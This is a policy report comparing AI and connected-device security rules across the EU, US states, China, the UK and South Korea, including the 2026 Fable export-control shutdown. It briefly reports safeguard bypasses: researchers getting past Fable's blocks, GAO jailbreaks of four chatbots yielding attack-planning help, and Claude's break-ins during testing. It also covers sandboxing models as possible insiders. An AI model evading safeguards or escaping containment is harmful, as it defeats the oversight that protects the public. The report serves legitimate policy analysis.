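The case for letting developers write their own rules is that legislators could not have known in 2025 which tests would matter in 2027, so a list in a statute would soon be out of date. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and a developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law. But a developer's lawyers have good reason to cut specific commitments, because detailed promises create much more legal risk than vague ones. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

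Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The penalty clause applies only to large developers and sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for large developers. For Alphabet, it is less than a nine-thousandth of the largest EU fine. A developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors who relied on a false statement.

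### New York: a stricter bill that came to resemble California's

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to have a detailed written protocol for testing for such a risk, and to keep enough information about their tests for someone else to repeat them. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

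Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and the separate testing requirements. A large developer must still publish and follow a framework, and publish a report with each new model. As in California, the law therefore requires only the testing that the developer has promised, and the reports disclose what it chose to do.

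New York kept a few stricter provisions. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### China: an official check before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have been binding since August 2023. They set no compute threshold and cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. A small company's chatbot can therefore fall under them, but a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally does not.

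In China, an AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators apply this rule to nearly every public chatbot. The developer tests its own service and sends a report of the results, with information about its training data and filters, to the agency's provincial branch. Officials there examine the file and try out the service, and the national office makes the final decision. By the end of March 2025, the agency had registered 346 services. A company whose app only calls a model that is already filed goes through a lighter provincial registration.

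Although the process is called filing, a developer that does not pass it cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public. In that respect, China is stricter before release than the EU. But the assessment mainly checks for discrimination, violations of privacy and content that the state forbids, and a model could do well on it without anyone measuring whether it helps with a cyberattack. The regulator can warn a company, order corrections, suspend the service or have foreign services blocked. Other laws, such as those on data protection, provide for fines.

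### The UK and South Korea

The UK has no binding law aimed at frontier models. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has relied only on voluntary arrangements. Its AI Security Institute tests some models before release with the developers' agreement, and its cybersecurity code for AI is also voluntary.

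South Korea's AI Basic Act has been binding since 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that also meet further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

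### When a product falls under both device and AI law

If the maker of a baby monitor added software that infers whether a child is happy or frightened from the child's face and voice, the monitor would probably fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act lists emotion recognition as a "high-risk" use, a category for applications that is separate from systemic risk in models.

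The high-risk rules include requirements for risk management, good training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Digital Omnibus postponed them. For listed uses such as emotion recognition, they now start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. For AI used as a safety component in products under certain other EU laws, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council also clarified that software used only for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, so a feature that picks the best photos of the baby would not count.

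Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the monitor counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and the maker's declaration of conformity covers the security that the AI Act requires. The maker must still meet the AI Act's other rules for high-risk systems, and cannot use an internal check under the AI Act to avoid an outside security assessment that the Cyber Resilience Act requires for the monitor.

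The high-risk rules are more lenient towards older designs than the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to each unit supplied. Under the high-risk rules, one lawful sale before the start date exempts all later units of the same model unless the design changes significantly. A monitor launched in autumn 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them.

Article 12 covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, so the developer of a frontier model has to meet its cybersecurity duty under Article 55 separately. If the monitor's maker builds such a model into its product, it has a right to documentation from the developer. According to Mondaq, the maker can also complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules.

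It is less clear whether a model that people download is itself a "product with digital elements" under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission issued its final guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats software as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if it runs elsewhere and they merely access it. By that test, a model that a company downloads and runs on its own machines looks like a product, and a chatbot in a web browser does not. The phone app for the same chatbot is a product, however, and the model in the data centre might come under the Act as part of it, just as the baby monitor's cloud service does.

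One argument against treating weights as a product is that the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that do nothing until a program runs them. This argument is weaker when the download includes the program, as it often does. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may later publish guidance on how the two Acts interact, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

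Even if the Cyber Resilience Act covers model weights, a developer that gives its model away and makes no money from it could use the Act's exemption for free and open-source software. It would then not have to provide security updates under that Act. If the model crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer would still have to notify the Commission and test the model for systemic risks.

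## Can the US government insist on testing a model before release?

No US law requires a developer to let the federal government test a frontier model before release. Federal officials test models under voluntary agreements, and President Trump said in a June 2026 executive order that he was not creating a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI then limited its next launch at the government's request. A developer can probably still refuse a test and lawfully release its model, but few would now want to.

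### From a duty to report to voluntary agreements

The first federal rule on the subject, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required companies only to report. Those training the largest models, or planning to, had to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their red-teaming had found. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not set a minimum amount of testing or let officials hold up a release.

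A president needs a statute to impose a duty like this. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that presidents still have the authority to demand such information, so a future administration could try to revive the reporting duty without Congress. It is much less clear whether it could use the same law to obtain a model and test it.

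The testing itself has always been voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department's NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. By May 2026 the Center had agreements with five large US developers and had completed more than 40 assessments.

The Center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no authority to restrict a model, whatever its tests find. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether any of those assessments changed a model or delayed a launch.

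### What the June 2026 order set up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave selected partners access first so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House wanted similar early access to later models. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the original draft of the order called for up to 90 days of government access before release, while companies pushed for 14. The final figure was 30 days.

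Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
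3. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next and can use it to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power networks.

This threshold depends on ability, not compute, and because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't estimate in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order unless its cyber capabilities crossed the threshold.

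Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have the model to themselves, so the public may wait longer than a month.

The order sets no pass mark and gives officials no new power to stop a model's release. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a US law and policy site, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted the clause as rejecting an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, but said the benchmark was the foundation a mandatory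 system would need. Wilson Sonsini noted that the clause does not cover export controls, a gap that soon mattered more.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, alongside a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks Anthropic had meant to block. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

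The government never publicly identified a specific threat. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". On the public evidence, the Amazon researchers showed that Fable's safeguards had failed, but not that the model gave attackers much they couldn't get elsewhere.

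The legal basis was also weak. Commerce used a letter that tells a single company it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

The other problem is that using a chatbot may not count as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. The bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

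Commerce could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because rivals can train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. That argument would probably fail, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can recover the source code from it with much effort. By the same reasoning, the government has a much stronger claim to control who receives a model's weights than who may chat with it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the point in that case.

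Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos stayed limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Center when the controls began, so volunteering for tests had not protected it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, so other developers have no official statement of what would trigger or end such an order.

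On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. At least publicly, the government had only asked for this limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

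### The framework nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to reporters that they had finished on time but would not describe the contents. The official reportedly added that the government was not going to broadcast material to everyone "just because things are unclassified". The next day, officials discussed the framework with large technology companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

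Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the vetting plan, according to a leak reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials told the companies that the exemption includes Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open models are also not far behind. National Law Review reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard in July. The practical case for the exemption is stronger. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for tests by the NSA, and a programme that covered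 only American open models would have put them at a disadvantage. The Center can also test open models after release without anyone's permission, and has done so with several Chinese ones.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, from which the AI critic Gary Marcus learned almost nothing. His *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reproduces the first page. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its reasons.

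The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government argues that releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security", and relies partly on an exemption for classified records. Its use of that exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the official was wrong or someone classified the text afterwards. No court ruling on the dispute had emerged by early November.

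The government describes most of the other records as messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. It says that it drew the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. So officials were already approving companies' customers five weeks before the framework was finished, and they continued at least into September. The government identified only one record on the legal authority for the framework, a May draft of the executive order, and withheld that as well.

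### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, thinks the US government can insist on testing a model before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public gets it. He argues that after what happened to Anthropic, every later request carries an implicit threat. Conner's think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

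Events in June support this view, but there is much less evidence about what has happened since. The messages about trusted partners show that officials kept vetting customers, but not whether they delayed a launch or whether any developer refused to take part. Under a true licensing system, releasing a model without permission would be illegal, and nothing public suggests that skipping the tests is. The government's one proven means of coercion is an export-control power that a court might reject.

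A doubtful power can still be enough to make developers accept testing. A developer that challenged an order like the one of 12 June might win, but its main product could be offline for weeks in the meantime. Few companies would take that risk to avoid a 30-day review.

Critics also worry about how an administration might use this leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that officials who vet models before release could extract concessions about what the models say. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this feud explains the shutdown better than fear of the model does. There is no direct proof of that, and Conner himself accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

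Defenders of the arrangement make three main arguments. One is that secrecy protects the tests. The European Commission withholds its test questions too, so that developers can't train their models to answer them. A leaked US benchmark could also show a hostile government which abilities worry the NSA.

This is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but a poor one for hiding the procedure. The Commission publishes its rules and keeps only the questions secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, and suggests encryption as a precedent. For decades, public export rules specified the key length that would bring a product under control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A public threshold for AI models could work the same way. The Atlantic Council also wants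 a published notice period and a way to appeal.

The second argument is that review gives defenders time. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, their operators need to find and patch those flaws before criminals have the same tool. Altman said that the order "gets the balance right", and Google also praised it for helping defenders. This is the best argument for a delay, and it especially applies to Mythos. But its strength depends on who the trusted partners are. A large bank can probably patch its systems in a month, while a small water company may never receive the model or have the staff to use it. The list of partners is secret, so nobody outside can check. Defenders also lose their head start if a comparable open-weight model comes out in the meantime.

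The third argument is that formal regulation would go out of date too quickly. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that it would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it had gone through the process. Detailed test requirements might well become outdated that fast, but a right to written reasons or a limit on the length of a ban would not.

### What Congress might do

Many of the critics want the government to have more legal power over releases, with limits on its use. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a public model, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would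 expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Atlantic Council would also have the Center carry out the safety reviews, with the Bureau of Industry and Security acting only on the Center's written findings.

Four bills deal with parts of the problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Conner describes the other two, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the issues he raises. None has become law. In September Trump instead asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

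Once a model is public, federal investigators can test it without asking the developer. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained usable information for planning an attack using explosives or an attack on the power grid. The investigators ran too few trials to rank the four products. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. When the report came out on 18 November, she called for legislation and promised that one of the committee's first hearings would examine the risks of AI to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

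## What staff training and secure engineering do the rules ask for?

Device laws regulate the finished product and leave most decisions about staff and working methods to the maker. From December 2027, for example, a baby monitor on sale in the EU must have secure default settings, but the engineers who design it won't need security training. AI rules deal more with the developer's own staff and computers, partly because the model weights are stored on those computers, but many of these rules are voluntary.

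### Who has to train their staff

None of the essential security requirements in Annex I of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act concerns training. Article 10 instead requires national governments to promote skills, for instance through retraining for manufacturers' employees. The British and American device laws don't require training either.

The Act mentions staff qualifications in only one of its assessment procedures. A maker of baby monitors that does not fully apply harmonised standards can ask an outside body to approve its whole quality system. The auditors may then inspect records that include "qualification reports on the personnel concerned". The Act doesn't specify what those qualifications should be.

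Leaving training out of the law is defensible because a laboratory can check directly whether the monitor encrypts its video, and an engineer's course certificate is poor evidence about the product. A maker will also struggle to meet Annex I without people who understand encryption, so the law creates demand for those skills even though it doesn't require a course.

The UK government's code of practice for AI explicitly asks companies to cover AI in their security training, suit the training to each employee's role and take account of major new threats. It also asks them to train developers in secure coding and system design for AI. The code uses "shall" to mark these as requirements, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. Companies that follow the code can decide how long the training lasts and whether anyone has to pass a test.

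The EU has a binding but weak duty on staff knowledge. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required companies that supply AI systems or use them at work to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", roughly the ability to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission proposed removing the duty, but legislators kept a softer version. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Legislators gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

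The literacy duty applies to a frontier developer that offers an app, and to a maker of baby monitors that adds an AI feature. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts most AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The duty does not require security training, so a company could probably comply with a course that teaches staff to spot false answers but does not cover attacks.

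China's binding rules for chatbots require developers to train the people who label training data, mainly so that they follow the law.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, sets a standard for hiring instead. The teams that evaluate a model must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for. A team testing whether a model can help with biological weapons therefore needs someone who can tell a workable laboratory procedure from one that only sounds right. The chapter's examples of suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, and three years of work in a directly relevant field.

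### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI turned Britain's AI code into a standard, as it had already done with the device code. It published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) keeps the British code's 13 principles, and the first is still to raise awareness of threats. ETSI (2026) describes the standard as a baseline for AI systems in real-world use, including generative AI, from design to end of life.

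The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 does not bind developers. Only national standards bodies were obliged to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. Following the standard would give companies a presumption of compliance with a particular law only if the Commission accepted the standard for that law. The Estonian standards body's entry for it lists "None" under directives and regulations, and the standard cites the AI Act only as background. A developer that follows every clause therefore gains useful evidence of good practice, but no presumption that it complies with the Act.

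The standard can still become binding through contracts, for example if a hospital requires a supplier to meet it. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, which Hall wrote for the UK's technology department, suggests that organisations refer to the standard in procurement and supplier requirements. Parliament eventually made three parts of the device standard compulsory, but none of the AI standard.

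### What training achieves

The evidence for general awareness training is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a large US healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees and gave some of them training when they fell for one. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than the rest. The EU Code's security appendix relies on email filters to stop phishing, which looks like the better choice.

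For programmers, one experiment suggests that clear instructions may matter as much as knowledge. In *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) hired freelance developers to write code that stored users' passwords. Like the students in the team's earlier studies, the freelancers generally did not store the passwords securely unless the client asked. This supports writing requirements for the product. But many of the freelancers also had misconceptions about secure storage or used outdated methods, which a requirement alone would not fix. Neither experiment tested the kind of AI security course that the UK government recommends.

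### What a device maker must decide early

Several requirements in Annex I are hard to meet unless the maker plans for them from the start. The baby monitor must be secure in its default configuration, because many parents will never open the settings menu. The owner must also be able to reset it to its original state, which matters when a family sells it.

The maker must limit the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to get in. Engineers often build a connector into the circuit board for factory testing, or leave a remote login service running for their own convenience. They can easily leave both out of the final design. After the baby monitor is sold, an update can switch off the login service but can't remove the connector.

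The maker must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where appropriate, these should install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out or postpone them. The monitor therefore needs enough spare memory for an update, a way to check that the update comes from the maker, and a way to recover if the power fails halfway through. Where technically feasible, the maker must also supply security updates separately from new features, so that parents don't have to accept a redesigned app to get a fix.

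The last of these requirements is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in the product. If someone finds a flaw in a video library, the maker can search its lists for products that contain the library. But the European Union requires only that the list cover top-level components, the ones the maker built in directly, and not the components inside those. A list that meets this minimum could miss a case like Log4j, a widely used logging program with a serious flaw. In December 2021 many companies struggled to find out whether they were using Log4j because it was often inside other software.

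The maker doesn't have to publish its list of components, but it must take reasonable care when choosing components made by others. If it writes a fix for one of them, it must share the fix with whoever maintains that component. Volunteers who write free software may gain more from this rule than from any other in the Act.

### The equivalents for an AI model

Training data is a model's closest equivalent to a list of components. The UK government asks developers to record where they got public training data, including each web page's address and when they collected it. Developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If researchers report that someone tampered with a website for one week in March, the developer can check its records to see whether it copied the site that week. Removing the damage is harder than replacing a faulty video library because the data has influenced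 weights throughout the model, so the developer may have to retrain it.

The UK government asks AI developers to manage the risk from functions that a product doesn't need, such as a model's ability to read images in a text-only app. An attacker could hide instructions in an image, so the unused function is like a connector left on a device's circuit board. Developers should also give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its job.

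The code also requires developers to build and tune models in dedicated environments, separate from their other systems, where people and programs have only the access they need. Non-public training data must stay inside those environments. This separation depends on correct configuration, as Claude's break-ins during testing showed.

### Guarding the weights

An attacker can buy a baby monitor and take it apart at home, but to get the weights of a closed model, they have to break into the developer's systems or bribe an insider. The two EU laws reflect this difference. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require the monitor's maker to secure its company network as a whole, whereas the security duty in Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act covers the developer's physical infrastructure. That duty is binding, but the Act requires only "adequate" protection and leaves the details to the voluntary Code.

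A signatory first sets a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others it expects. The European Commission does not expressly list foreign governments, so a developer could try to leave them out, but it would have to defend that choice in its model report. The report must also explain how far the developer's security matches recognised guidance. The chapter's example is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the research institute RAND. The paper describes 38 methods of attack and five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

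The Code's security appendix then lists measures for weights that the developer has not released:

- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and gets an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only in temporary memory for legitimate use.
- It authorises each person and program that can reach the weights, and reviews the list at least every six months.
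- It limits how fast data can leave through any interface with access to the weights.

The speed limit works because weights are large. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in under three minutes. If the interface lets out only ten kilobytes per second, the same theft would take about 231 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice.

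Encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to decrypt the weights. The Code therefore asks for background checks on people who could get access, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. It also treats the model itself as a possible insider, so developers must run models in sandboxes (isolated environments meant to prevent a model from copying itself out) and check the training data for signs of tampering.

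A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing misuse, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the exemption could cover a model soon after its release. The Act contains no such exemption.

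### The role of NIST's guidance

No general US law sets secure engineering requirements for software companies, but NIST offers voluntary guidance. Its Secure Software Development Framework (2022) has four groups of practices: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. The first group includes training for each role. NIST describes the results to aim for and lets companies choose their tools, so a small device maker and a frontier AI developer can both use the framework.

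In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which the Biden administration had requested in its executive order. The profile tells developers to check the integrity of training data before using it and to protect model weights from theft and alteration. It remained available after President Trump revoked the order.

Guidance like this can become binding indirectly. In 2022 the White House began requiring federal agencies' software suppliers to declare that they followed practices from the framework, but in January 2026 it let each agency decide whether to require this. Under California's SB 53, if a large developer promises in its own published framework to follow NIST's profile, the attorney general can enforce that promise.

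### Are process rules just box-ticking?

Companies can easily satisfy some process rules on paper, with an attendance list for a course that nobody listened to or a threat assessment that no engineer has read. Defenders of such rules usually reply that defects cost least to fix during design, so the law should make companies look for them early.

The evidence that every delay makes a software defect much more expensive to fix is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues fixed in later phases did not consistently or substantially take more effort than issues fixed soon after they arose. The teams all used a disciplined development method, so the result may not apply to a maker rushing a cheap camera to market.

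The reply is much stronger for mistakes that nobody can undo after release. If a maker sells a million monitors that cannot receive updates, it can fix them only by recalling them. Similarly, a developer cannot get back stolen model weights. Rules on update mechanisms and the protection of weights address these cases, where a regulator that waited for the finished product would often be too late.

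Record-keeping has a different justification. A bill of materials or a log of training data lets the company find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw or poisoned website affects its products, though it does not make them safer on release day. An inspector can also test the record by naming a component and asking which products contain it. The case for general awareness courses is the weakest, because they are easy to document and the results from Ho and colleagues suggest they change very little.

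## What testing is required, and what counts as passing?

Most device and AI rules call for testing, but few define a passing result. A laboratory can pass or fail a baby monitor on each provision of the European device standard. In the EU, the developer of a frontier model must do testing that is much more open-ended, but largely decides for itself whether the results justify release. China's chatbot standard sets numerical pass marks, which a model can meet while giving unacceptable answers to one test question in ten.

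### How a password rule becomes a test

The first provision of EN 303 645, the European standard for consumer devices, requires passwords to be unique to each device or chosen by the owner, a rule British law later adopted. The provision applies once a device has left its factory-default state. ETSI's companion document, TS 103 701, turns each provision into a set of tests.

Under the 2021 edition, which ETSI has since revised, the maker first fills in two forms, one listing the provisions the device meets and the other describing how it meets them, including how the factory generates passwords. The laboratory then compares the description with the provisions (a "conceptual" check) and the device with the description (a "functional" check).

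For the baby monitor, the conceptual check is whether the factory's method would give every unit a different password. In the functional check, the laboratory does three things:

- It looks for logins that the maker did not document, for instance with a network scanner.
- If the maker says that owners must set their own password, it confirms that the monitor really makes them do so.
- It checks that any factory-set password on the monitor fits the maker's description.

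A password made from the monitor's network address would pass these tests, because no two monitors should share an address. But it would fail the tests for the next provision, which require the laboratory to check passwords for obvious patterns, common words and links to public information such as that address.

A laboratory with a single monitor can't check whether its password is unique. It has to infer this from the design, and it passes the monitor if it finds "no indication" that the factory departed from that design. If the maker described a good method but a production fault gave 50,000 units the same password, the laboratory might well miss it. ETSI doesn't prescribe tools or steps, so a laboratory could buy several monitors and compare their passwords, but it doesn't have to.

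Each test ends in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, the last being for cases where the maker has supplied too little information. A device fails overall if it fails any provision that the maker claimed to meet. If that provision is only a recommendation, however, the maker can withdraw the claim, give a reason and receive an overall pass on the same test results. Two devices with the same verdict may therefore differ substantially in security. ETSI suggests publishing the list of claims with the verdict, which would let buyers see the difference.

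Some provisions leave more of the test design to the laboratory. To test whether updates are secure, it must devise its own attacks, such as changing one byte of a signed update to see whether the monitor rejects it. ETSI assumes an attacker of basic ability, so a pass is decent evidence that a device resists common attacks but weak evidence that it would resist a skilled team working for weeks.

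British law does not require these tests, although a maker can use the results to support its statement of compliance. In the EU, following EN 303 645 gives a maker no presumption of compliance with the radio rules or the Cyber Resilience Act. According to ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security*, the standard is not suitable for direct use as a harmonised standard under either.

### Decision trees for wireless devices

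For the EU's radio rules, makers can use the EN 18031 standards instead. Each requirement has a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "pass", "fail" or "not applicable". The maker records each answer and the reasons for it. The assessor then checks the paperwork and the device, much as in ETSI's method.

For a factory-set password, a simplified version of the tree looks like this:

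1. Does the login use a factory-set password? If not, the requirement does not apply.
2. Must the owner change the password before or at first use? If so, the device passes.
3. If not, is the password both unique to each unit and strong by the standards of current good practice? If so, the device passes. Otherwise it fails.

The main benefit of a decision tree is that two assessors who agree on the facts should reach the same verdict. A maker that calls a requirement "not applicable" also has to show which answer led to that result. But assessors can still disagree about what counts as strong, and a tree can also be wrong, which is why the Commission restricted the presumption of compliance for devices that owners can use without a password.

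### No "known exploitable vulnerabilities"

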